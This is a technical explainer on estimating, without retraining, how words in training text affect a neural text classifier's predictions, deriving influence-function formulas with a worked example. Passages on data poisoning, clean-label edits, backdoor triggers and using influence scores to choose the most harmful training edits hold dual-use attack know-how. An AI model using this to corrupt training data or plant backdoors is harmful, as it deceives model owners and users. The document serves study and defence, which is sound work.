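# How features of training text affect a neural classifier's predictions: fast estimates and their use in attack and defence

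## What does it mean for a word in the training data to affect a prediction?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Developers gather examples that people have labelled, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. A prediction therefore depends on both the text the classifier receives and the text it was trained on, and changing the wording of either can change the label. Researchers who study the training text want to estimate, without retraining the classifier, how much a given prediction depends on particular words in the training examples. Such estimates can help an attacker corrupt a classifier, but they can also help its owner find the corruption or explain errors that no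 attack caused.

Most of this work concerns neural networks of modest size, not the large language models behind chatbots, although those can also classify reviews. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two approaches on four English benchmarks. The smaller classifiers were about as accurate, often more so, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The chatbot models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken both, so the accuracy result may already be out of date. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) also found trained classifiers more accurate, on Turkish shopping reviews, largely because the chatbot models tended to label neutral reviews positive or negative. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), however, the large models matched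 or beat the trained classifier on sentiment, and the trained classifier beat most of them only on topic and genre. The case for using a small trained classifier on film reviews therefore probably rests more on price and control of the training data than on accuracy.

### From words to a label

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses the review "i loved it!" as a test case. Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a Google network used throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each token has an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings.

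These lists depend on the labels attached to the training text as well as on the text itself. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Maas, Daly and colleagues computed word embeddings from film reviews with and without the reviewers' ratings. Without the ratings, the nearest neighbours of "ghastly" included "predators", "tube" and "baffled", presumably because those words occur in reviews of the same kinds of film. When they added the ratings, the neighbours became words like "atrocious" and "appalling".

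The embeddings then pass through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable constants in this arithmetic are the model's parameters, written together as $\theta$, and the smaller BERT has 110 million of them. At the end comes a score $s_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the text and $y$ is a label. Scores of 2.0 for "positive" and −0.2 for "negative" give a probability of about 0.90 that the review is positive.

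Training requires a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers it is usually $L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, with $y$ the correct label. If the correct label has probability 0.9 the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. With $n$ training examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, the aim is to find the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta)$$

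The procedure works through the examples in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

Training a classifier from random parameters would take a lot of labelled text, so developers normally start from a network whose parameters are already useful. Devlin and colleagues produced one such network, BERT, by hiding 15% of the tokens in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles, some 3.3 billion words, and training the network to predict them. The second stage, fine-tuning, takes less computation. The developer adds one output layer for the task and continues training on labelled examples, with all the parameters free to change. Below, "training data" means these labelled examples unless the text says otherwise.

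A word in the training data affects predictions by changing the parameters the classifier learns. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT on 25,000 film reviews, using three passes in batches of 32, settings that Devlin and colleagues used for other tasks. Training then takes about 2,300 steps, and each review is used in three of them. If a review contains "loved", the word's embedding alters the review's scores, and hence the gradient at those three steps. Each later step therefore starts from slightly different parameters, and the final parameters determine every prediction.

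### The question that retraining would answer

A training feature is one part of the input of one training example; for text, a word, or its embedding. To measure the effect of a training word directly, one would edit it, train the model again and compare the predictions. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters from the original data and $\tilde\theta$ for those from the data with one word changed in one review. The effect on a test review $x_{\text{test}}$ is

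$$\Delta = p_{\tilde\theta}(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) - p_{\hat\theta}(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}})$$

and a positive $\Delta$ means that the edit raised the probability of the label $y_{\text{test}}$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that most later work builds on, posed two questions of this form: what would the model predict if a training example were absent, and what if its input values were slightly different? A word swap fits neither perfectly. The example stays in the data, but the change from "loved" to "liked" is a jump from one embedding to another, with no valid words in between.

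The definition also leaves open what replaces the word, so a training word has an effect only relative to a particular replacement. Meng and colleagues replace the word with a placeholder for "unknown word". Replacing it with "hated" instead, while keeping the label "positive", is a different edit, and we should expect a different $\Delta$.

Two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, because the procedure shuffles the examples and starts the new output layer with random values. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning of their larger model so unstable on some small datasets that they ran it several times and kept the best result. Anyone measuring the effect of one word has to hold these random choices fixed or average over many runs. Otherwise $\Delta$ may reflect those choices more than the word.

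Doing this for every word is out of the question. The standard collection of film reviews, usually called IMDB after the website the reviews come from, has 25,000 labelled reviews for training, according to Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) gives an average length of 227 words. Blanking out each word once would thus take

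$$25{,}000 \times 227 \approx 5.7 \text{ million}$$

training runs. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports between one and ten hours per run on six graphics cards, for four datasets of which IMDB had the fewest examples. At one hour each, the job would keep those six cards busy for about 650 years. And that covers blanks only. Trying each of BERT's 30,000 tokens in every position would take roughly 170 billion runs.

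These figures are rough. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives a higher average length, 292, and reports that about one review in eight exceeds 512, a common limit on how many tokens the classifier takes in. Words beyond the limit are cut off and have no effect. Still, no plausible correction to the figures makes the job feasible. But a single run takes only about an hour, so researchers can check a few estimates against actual retraining.

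### Explaining a prediction by its input, its training examples, or the words in them

Much of the older work on explaining classifiers takes the trained model as given and looks for the words in the test input that drive the prediction. One common measure is the saliency score, the gradient of a label's probability with respect to a word's embedding, which shows roughly how much the probability would change if the embedding changed slightly. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a reviewer writes that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to lower one's expectations, and the classifier labels the review positive. The saliency scores identify "best" as the influential word, but they don't explain why it counts so heavily in a sentence that contains no praise.

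Koh and Liang instead looked for the explanation in the training data, ranking whole training examples by their effect on the prediction. For a classifier trained on reviews, the result is a list of reviews, which may be enough if they are short. But a 227-word review could affect the prediction because of one phrase, several phrases together, or a wrong label, and the ranking does not show which.

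Meng and colleagues combined the two approaches. They traced the weight on "best" in the test review to training examples, and then to individual words in those examples. The examples included "in fact, the best in recent memory" and "another best of the year selection". Both use "best" as praise, and the model had not distinguished this use from the idiom "the best way to". The result is an estimate made without retraining the model, and one hand-picked case is weak evidence that the method works in general. A developer could still act on the diagnosis, for instance by adding reviews that use the idiom. Tracing a test prediction to parts of training examples is called training-feature attribution.

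### Altering the input versus altering the training data

Anyone who can change the words can also exploit the classifier's dependence on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a test input so that a trained model mislabels it. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples before or during training, which corrupts the parameters the model learns. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by rewording a message, or poison the filter by corrupting the messages its owner will use to train it. After poisoning the filter, the spammer need not alter later messages.

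Spam filters were among the earliest targets of attacks on training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 study of a filter that scored emails by the words in them. After spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence entered the training data, correctly labelled as spam, the filter gave legitimate emails higher spam scores. Opportunities for such attacks are common because developers collect so much data from anonymous sources on the web. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can realistically inspect every example in a very large dataset.

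How alarming an attack is depends on its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between; one might lack the actual training data but have similar data. White-box assumptions are rarely realistic, but NIST defends them as a way to test a system against the worst case. They matter here because estimating the effect of a training word requires gradients, which are computed from a model. An attacker without access to the victim's model has to train a substitute and hope that the results carry over.

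Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks meant to lower overall accuracy from attacks on particular inputs, which are harder to notice because they leave performance on other inputs intact.

An attacker who can alter training text but not its labels is limited to clean-label edits. NIST defines these only by the attacker's lack of control over the labels. Work on images often adds a second requirement. In the attacks that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the altered picture must still look like the original, so that its label appears correct to a person checking it. An attacker can meet both requirements when changing pixels, but a word edit can meet the first and fail the second. For example, replacing "loved" with "hated" in a positive review leaves the label unchanged, yet any reader would now call the label wrong. Every word change is visible, so the best an attacker can do is choose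 one that reads naturally.

When a trigger phrase appears in an input, a poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen output. On other inputs the model performs as usual, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the problem. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. NIST counts backdoors as attacks that require control of both training and test data, since someone has to put the trigger into the input. But the attacker doesn't have to do this if the trigger is, for example, a film title that reviewers will type anyway.

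### Where the idea comes from

The retraining question is older than neural networks. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far the fitted coefficients of a regression move when the analyst deletes one data point. Answering this for all $n$ points seems to require $n + 1$ regressions. Cook showed that one is enough, because the distance works out to

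$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients, $t_i$ measures how badly point $i$ fits, and $v_i$ grows as the point's input values become more unusual. All of these come from the single fit to the full data. In Cook's first example, US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the worst-fitting year was 1956, but the most influential was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. A bad fit and a large influence are different things. Statisticians produced many more such diagnostics over the following years, and Cook and Weisberg (1982) gave them a book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

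Research on poisoning used a similar calculation to design attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) studied a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They calculated how its solution shifts as a single training point moves, and used this to find the most harmful point. In the runs they display, which used 100 training images of handwritten digits, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training data, which they conceded was generally unrealistic, but a real attacker could draw a substitute set from the same source.

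Koh and Liang combined the two lines of research in 2017. They made the statisticians' calculation, which early studies had tried on datasets as small as 24 points, practical for neural networks. They also showed that, for continuous inputs such as pixels, using this calculation to alter training examples is mathematically equivalent to the attack of Biggio and colleagues. Their formula covers discrete changes too, such as replacing one word with another, but they did not test an attack that uses such changes.

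## How can the effect of an edited training example be estimated without retraining?

Editing a training example means replacing one text in the data with another. Koh and Liang treat the replacement as gradual, with weight in the training loss shifting from the original example to the edited copy. They calculate how fast the model's parameters change as the shift begins, then multiply that rate by the size of the full shift to estimate the total change in the parameters.

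### Changing the weight of one example

Write $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ for the average training loss, in which every example has weight $1/n$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes it. (Meng and colleagues give the weight for removal as $-1$, a slip that does not carry over into their later formulas.)

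At a minimum the gradient is zero. With $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this means

$$\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

The new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is unknown, but for small $\epsilon$ it lies close to the old one, and over a short distance the gradient of $R$ changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved:

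$$\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) \approx \nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta) + H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $j$ changes as parameter $k$ increases. The term $\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. In the term that already contains $\epsilon$, using $\hat\theta$ in place of $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ adds an error of order $\epsilon^2$, which is negligible. That leaves $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$. Solving for the parameter change and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

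$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

With only one parameter, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ means dividing by the curvature. If the loss on $z$ has slope 0.6 and the average loss has curvature 2, the influence is −0.3. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameter down because that lowers the loss on $z$. If the average loss were flatter, the parameter would move further, because moving it would raise the average loss less. With many parameters, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ adjusts for the curvature in every direction. BERT's Hessian would have 110 million rows and as many columns, so researchers approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the gradient.

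### From the parameters to a prediction

A developer usually cares about how an edit affects a prediction, not the parameters. The chain rule gives the rate at which the test loss changes with the edit as the rate at which the parameters change with the edit, multiplied by the rate at which the test loss changes with the parameters.

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\,\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

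The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number. If it is positive, giving $z$ more weight raises the test loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) therefore calls examples with positive influence harmful to the test prediction and those with negative influence helpful. Some authors use the opposite sign convention, in which a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction. A reader comparing rankings from two papers has to check which convention each uses.

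Since $L = -\log p$, a small change in the loss changes the probability $p$ by about $-p$ times that amount. If the classifier gives the correct label probability 0.9 and the estimated loss rises by 0.01, the probability falls by about 0.009. This change is an estimate of $\Delta$, which would otherwise require retraining to measure.

The formula is easier to interpret for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights that many spam filters use. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model gives label $y$ probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, and Koh and Liang obtain

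$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$$

The two $\sigma$ factors are the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong label for the test example and the training example. A training example therefore has little influence if the model already fits it confidently and much more if the model fits it badly. The last factor measures the similarity of the two inputs, adjusted for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights involved.

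The $H^{-1}$ adjustment can reverse the sign. Koh and Liang trained such a model to tell handwritten ones from sevens and recomputed the influences without $H^{-1}$. Every training image with the test image's label then appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$ can't be negative. With $H^{-1}$ restored, many of the harmful images shared the test image's label. Word counts are never negative either, so a classifier that counts words would show the same false pattern if $H^{-1}$ were omitted.

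### Swapping an example for an edited copy

Let $\tilde z$ be the edited copy of $z$, for example the same review with "liked" in place of "loved". Moving weight $\epsilon$ from one to the other gives the minimum of

$$R(\theta) + \epsilon L(\tilde z,\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The earlier derivation goes through with the difference of two gradients where there was one. The parameters start to move at the rate

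$$\mathcal{I}(\tilde z) - \mathcal{I}(z) = -H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

The original example has weight $1/n$, so the swap is complete at $\epsilon = 1/n$. With $\tilde\theta$ again for the retrained parameters,

$$\tilde\theta - \hat\theta \approx +\frac{1}{n}\big(\mathcal{I}(\tilde z) - \mathcal{I}(z)\big)$$

This is replacement influence. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top$ gives the estimated change in a test loss, exactly as before.

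Koh and Liang print a minus sign where this formula has a plus. Their formula for small changes, a few lines later, has the correct sign, so the minus is a misprint, perhaps left over from the formula for removing an example. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study of data poisoning, repeats the derivation with a plus. Anyone who programmed the misprinted formula would choose edits with the opposite of the intended effect.

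Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) reached the same estimate in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* while working on a different problem, how to remove names, phone numbers and other private details from a trained model whose owner may no longer hold all the original data. Their version has the correct sign, and it lacks the factor $1/n$ only because they sum the training losses instead of averaging them. They also apply it to many edits at once by summing the gradient differences. An edit may change the label as well as the words, since the derivation doesn't require the label to stay the same.

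An example's influence poorly predicts the effect of editing it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that affect whether a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models, they selected the examples with the highest and lowest influence, 2.5% of the training data at a time. Doubling the examples' weight or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses but not the questions moved the behaviour in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. They then recomputed each example's influence with its new response, holding the model and the curvature fixed. Examples whose influence had been negative now had positive influence. The replacement influence is the difference between the two values (before the factor $1/n$), so calculating it requires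 both.

### Small changes to the input

Suppose now that the input consists of continuous numbers, such as pixel values, and that the edit adds a small amount $\delta$ to them: $\tilde z = (x+\delta, y)$. The difference of the gradients is then roughly proportional to $\delta$:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \approx \big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

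The matrix in brackets, $M$ for short, is the mixed derivative. It has a row for each parameter and a column for each input feature, and each entry gives the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as one feature increases. Substituting this into the replacement formula and applying the chain rule gives perturbation influence, the derivative of the test loss with respect to the training input:

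$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\frac{1}{n}\,M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

This vector contains one number per input feature. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of $\delta$ and adding the results gives the estimated change in the test loss. Koh and Liang leave $1/n$ out of the definition and include it later, which changes the scale but not the direction. One calculation covers every small edit, whereas replacement influence requires a separate gradient for each candidate edit. An attacker who wants to raise the test loss can use the sign of each number to decide whether to increase or decrease the corresponding pixel.

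The same numbers can also be used to explain a prediction. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, computed such a map for photographs, but they differentiated a simpler score that doesn't require the Hessian, the cosine similarity between the training and test gradients. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

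With text, $x$ would be the list of word embeddings and $\delta$ the change from the old word's embedding to the new one's. That change need not be small, and the gradient may be far from linear between "loved" and "hated". A network like BERT also learns its embeddings during training, so a word swap changes which embedding the review helps to train, and shifting the embedding of "loved" towards that of "hated" does not capture this.

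Replacement influence avoids both problems because it gradually shifts weight from the original text to the edited one and never evaluates a text between them. A dataset can meaningfully count the "loved" version at 99% and the "hated" version at 1%, even though no word lies 1% of the way from one to the other. Koh and Liang therefore write that the approximation holds for an edit of any size. The formula does apply to any edit, but its accuracy can still depend on the edit. Warnecke and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for models with a strictly convex loss and a penalty on large parameters. They measured the error by the gradient of the training loss on the edited data at the estimated parameters, which would be zero after true retraining. The bound grows with the square of the size of the edit and with the square of the number of examples edited. It limits only how large the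 error can get, but it gives no reason to assume that the estimate is as accurate for a drastic rewrite as for a change of one word.

### A worked example with two words

The gap between the two estimates shows up in a model small enough to solve by hand. Its inputs record whether a review contains the words "good" and "plot", and its score for a review is $\theta^\top x$. The loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta^\top x - y)^2$, with no penalty on the parameters. The three training reviews are:

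| Review | Features (good, plot) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1, 0) | +1 |
| "plot" | (0, 1) | −1 |
| "good plot" | (1, 1) | +1 |

The best-fitting parameters are $\hat\theta = (4/3, -2/3)$. The three scores are 4/3, −2/3 and 2/3, so the errors (score minus label) are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. Each gradient is the error times the features, and the three gradients, $(1/3, 0)$, $(0, 1/3)$ and $(-1/3, -1/3)$, sum to zero, as they must at a minimum. The Hessian and its inverse are

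$$H = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting "good" from the third review changes it to $(0,1)$, with label +1. We want to know how this edit changes the score of a test review consisting of the single word "good". That score is the first parameter, which is 4/3 before the edit.

The edited data contain "plot" once with label −1 and once with label +1, so retraining gives the best fit $\tilde\theta = (1, 0)$. The score falls by 1/3.

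**Replacement influence.** At the old parameters, the edited review has score −2/3 and error −5/3, so its gradient is $(0, -5/3)$. Subtracting the original gradient gives $(1/3, -4/3)$. The estimated parameter change is

$$-\frac{1}{3}H^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1/3\\ -4/3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2/3\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

so the predicted fall is 2/3, twice the true one but in the right direction. With the misprinted minus sign it would have been a rise of 2/3.

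**Perturbation influence.** For this loss the mixed derivative is $x\hat\theta^\top + (\hat\theta^\top x - y)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The edit is $\delta = (-1, 0)$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -2/3\\ 4/3 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ -4/3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -\frac{1}{3}H^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ -4/3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2/9\\ 5/9\end{pmatrix}$$

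The prediction is a rise of 2/9, which has the wrong sign.

The derivative itself is correct. It answers a question about a slight reduction in "good", and a deletion is not slight. If the feature could take values between 1 and 0, removing it bit by bit would change the test score as follows:

| Share of "good" removed | Retraining | Replacement influence | Perturbation influence |
|---|---|---|---|
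| 10% | +0.019 | +0.013 | +0.022 |
| 25% | +0.033 | 0 | +0.056 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.111 | +0.111 |
| 100% | −0.333 | −0.667 | +0.222 |

The score does rise at first. The model already scores the third review too low, and weakening "good" lowers that score further, so training raises the weight on "good" to compensate. But the review's effect on that weight is its error times the amount of "good" in it, which is zero once the word is gone. Perturbation influence extends the initial trend in a straight line, so it predicts a strong upward effect from a review that no longer contains the word.

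Replacement influence computes the change in the gradient correctly. Its error comes entirely from using the Hessian of the original data, even though the edit has changed a third of that data. For a squared loss, the Hessian of the edited data would give the exact answer, but each candidate edit would then need its own Hessian.

Replacement influence becomes more accurate as the dataset grows, but perturbation influence predicts the wrong sign at any dataset size, because adding data does not reduce the distance between a word and its absence. Suppose each of the three reviews occurs 100 times and the edit affects one copy. Retraining lowers the score by 0.00662. Replacement influence predicts a fall of 0.00667, less than 1% too large, while perturbation influence predicts a rise of 0.00222.

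Splitting a prediction into exact contributions from the training data does not show the effect of an edit either. Bacha and George show that in linear regression a prediction can be split into a contribution from each feature of each training example. In their illustration, only one training point has a nonzero second feature, so the whole prediction for a test point that lies along that feature comes from that training point. In the two-word model, the same split gives "good" in the third review a contribution of +2/3 to the test score and "plot" in that review −1/3. All the contributions add up to the test score of 4/3. Yet deleting that "plot" and retraining lowers the score by 1/3, although removing a negative contribution should raise it. This happens because the edit changes how the model weighs all the other examples, which the split holds fixed.

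### Measuring something other than the loss

The chain rule used only one fact about the test loss, that it changes smoothly with the parameters. For any other quantity $f(\theta)$ with this property,

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

and the estimated effect of an edit on $f$ is $\frac{1}{n}\big(\mathcal{I}_f(\tilde z) - \mathcal{I}_f(z)\big)$. Rosser and colleagues use, among other things, the difference between a language model's log-probabilities for two animal names. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies the method to a model's grammatical preferences. The predicted label itself would not do, since it stays constant and then jumps. Luo and colleagues faced this problem with refusals, which one can only count, and used the average log-probability of a set of refusing answers as a substitute.

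A nonlinear $f$ adds its own error to the estimate. Suppose $f$ is the two-word model's squared-error loss on the test review "good" with label +1, which is 1/18 before the edit. Replacement influence predicts that deleting "good" from the third review lowers this loss by 2/9, to −1/6, although a squared error cannot be negative. The actual loss after retraining is zero.

Meng and colleagues chose a saliency score as their $f$. To get a single number for a test word with embedding $e$, they add up the components of the gradient:

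$$s(\theta) = \sum_j \frac{\partial\, p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}})}{\partial e_j}$$

Other ways of finding the important words in an input exist, but Meng and colleagues needed one that they could differentiate with respect to the parameters. The sum is a somewhat arbitrary summary, since large positive and negative components can cancel. Its influence function follows directly:

$$\mathcal{I}_s(z) = -\nabla_\theta s(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

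A positive value means that giving training example $z$ more weight raises the word's saliency score. For the misread review, a training example with a high value would help to explain why the classifier relies on "best".

To get from the training example to word $t$ in it, Meng and colleagues compare the example with $\tilde z_t$, a copy in which their placeholder stands in for that word. The word-erasure score is

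$$E_t = \mathcal{I}_s(z) - \mathcal{I}_s(\tilde z_t) = \nabla_\theta s(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z_t,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

The order of subtraction is original minus edited, the reverse of replacement influence, so a positive score means that the word raises the saliency and that blanking the word out would lower the saliency by about $E_t/n$. The two orders are easy to mix up. Meng and colleagues' printed rule for lowering a saliency score selects the edit with the largest replacement influence, which by their own definition would raise the score.

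In the two-word model, the derivative of the score with respect to "good" is the first parameter, so the earlier calculation also gives word-erasure scores. In the third review, "good" has a word-erasure score of 2 and "plot" has a score of 1. This ranking is misleading with only three training reviews, because deleting either word and retraining lowers the parameter by 1/3. With 300 reviews, retraining confirms the two-to-one ratio. The word-erasure scores do not add up to the influence of the whole review, which is 1/3, because deleting one word leaves the label and the other word in place.

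Replacing text with a blank placeholder is not quite the same as deleting it. Warnecke and colleagues show that for models that start by taking a weighted sum of their inputs, setting a feature to zero throughout the data is equivalent to removing it. In BERT, however, a placeholder still occupies a position in the sentence, and the network can respond to it.

Research on language models uses the term "per-token influence" for something other than the word-erasure score. A language model learns to predict every token of its training text, so its loss and gradient are both sums with one term per token. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual version, which measures the effect of each training token's own term on the whole test text. This treats the token as something to predict, whereas the word-erasure score treats a word as part of the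 input. A review classifier has only one label per review, so its loss can't be split by token in this way.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumed that training had reached an exact minimum, so that $\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta)$ could be dropped. It also assumed that the loss was smooth, so that second derivatives could be used, and strictly convex, so that $H$ could be inverted. A strictly convex loss curves upwards in every direction and so has only one minimum. Treating the gradient as linear was valid only if the edit changed the parameters slightly.

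The last condition can fail even when the change is simply to remove an example. In the two-word model, removing the third review lowers the score of "good" by 1/3, but the estimated fall is only 1/9. In linear regression, the exact parameter change is the estimate divided by $1 - v$, where $v$ is the measure of how unusual an input is from Cook's formula. For the third review $v$ is 2/3, so the true change is three times the estimate. In a large dataset, most examples have a $v$ close to zero and the correction hardly matters, but a review full of rare words could be an exception.

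Assuming a single minimum also leaves out the randomness of training, because every successful run would then end at that minimum, whatever the order of the examples. The formula therefore compares the minima before and after the edit and has no term for the path between them.

Neural networks violate the first two conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that large networks have many equally good minima and that training usually stops before reaching any of them, so $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace $H$ with a similar matrix that always has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the resulting formula describes how the model changes when it is kept close to its trained state, rather than after full retraining.

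If training stops only slightly short of a minimum and $H$ still has an inverse, the damage is limited. Koh and Liang consider a single step towards the minimum after the change in weight, using the curvature to set its length and direction. With $g$ for the gradient that remains when training stops, the step is approximately

$$-H^{-1}g - \epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The first part is the progress that further training would have made anyway, and the second is $\epsilon$ times the influence. Since the first part is the same whichever example gets the extra weight, comparisons between examples still hold to this order of approximation.

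## How are the estimates made affordable for large text models?

The formulas for replacement and perturbation influence both contain $H^{-1}$, which is infeasible to compute for a network like BERT. With $p = 110$ million parameters, the Hessian has $p^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{16}$ entries, which would fill about 48 petabytes at four bytes each. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives about 12 petabytes, which implies one byte per entry. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. The $p^3$ term alone is $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would take about 42 years at $10^{15}$ operations a second. Practical methods either compute the product of $H^{-1}$ and a single gradient without forming the matrix, or replace $H^{-1}$ with something simpler.

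### Solving for one vector

Let $f$ be the measured quantity, such as a test loss or a saliency score, and define

$$u = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$$

The influence of a training example is then $-u^\top\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the estimated effect of swapping $z$ for $\tilde z$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,u^\top\big(\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

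Because $u$ does not depend on the training example, we compute it only once per test input. Each training example or edited copy then requires one gradient and one dot product. In the two-word model, where $f$ is the score of "good", $u$ is $(2, -1)$. The gradients of the three reviews then give influences of −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 without using the Hessian again.

Retraining the classifier with each word of the IMDB reviews blanked out in turn would take 5.7 million training runs, or 650 years. Once $u$ is known, the estimates need only 5.7 million gradients. A single training run with three passes over 25,000 reviews computes 75,000 such gradients, so the estimates take about as much computation as 76 runs, or roughly three days.

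Finding $u$ means solving $Hu = \nabla_\theta f$. The usual methods need the Hessian only in products $Hv$ with some vector $v$, and these are cheap. Such a Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta R(\theta)^\top v\big)$$

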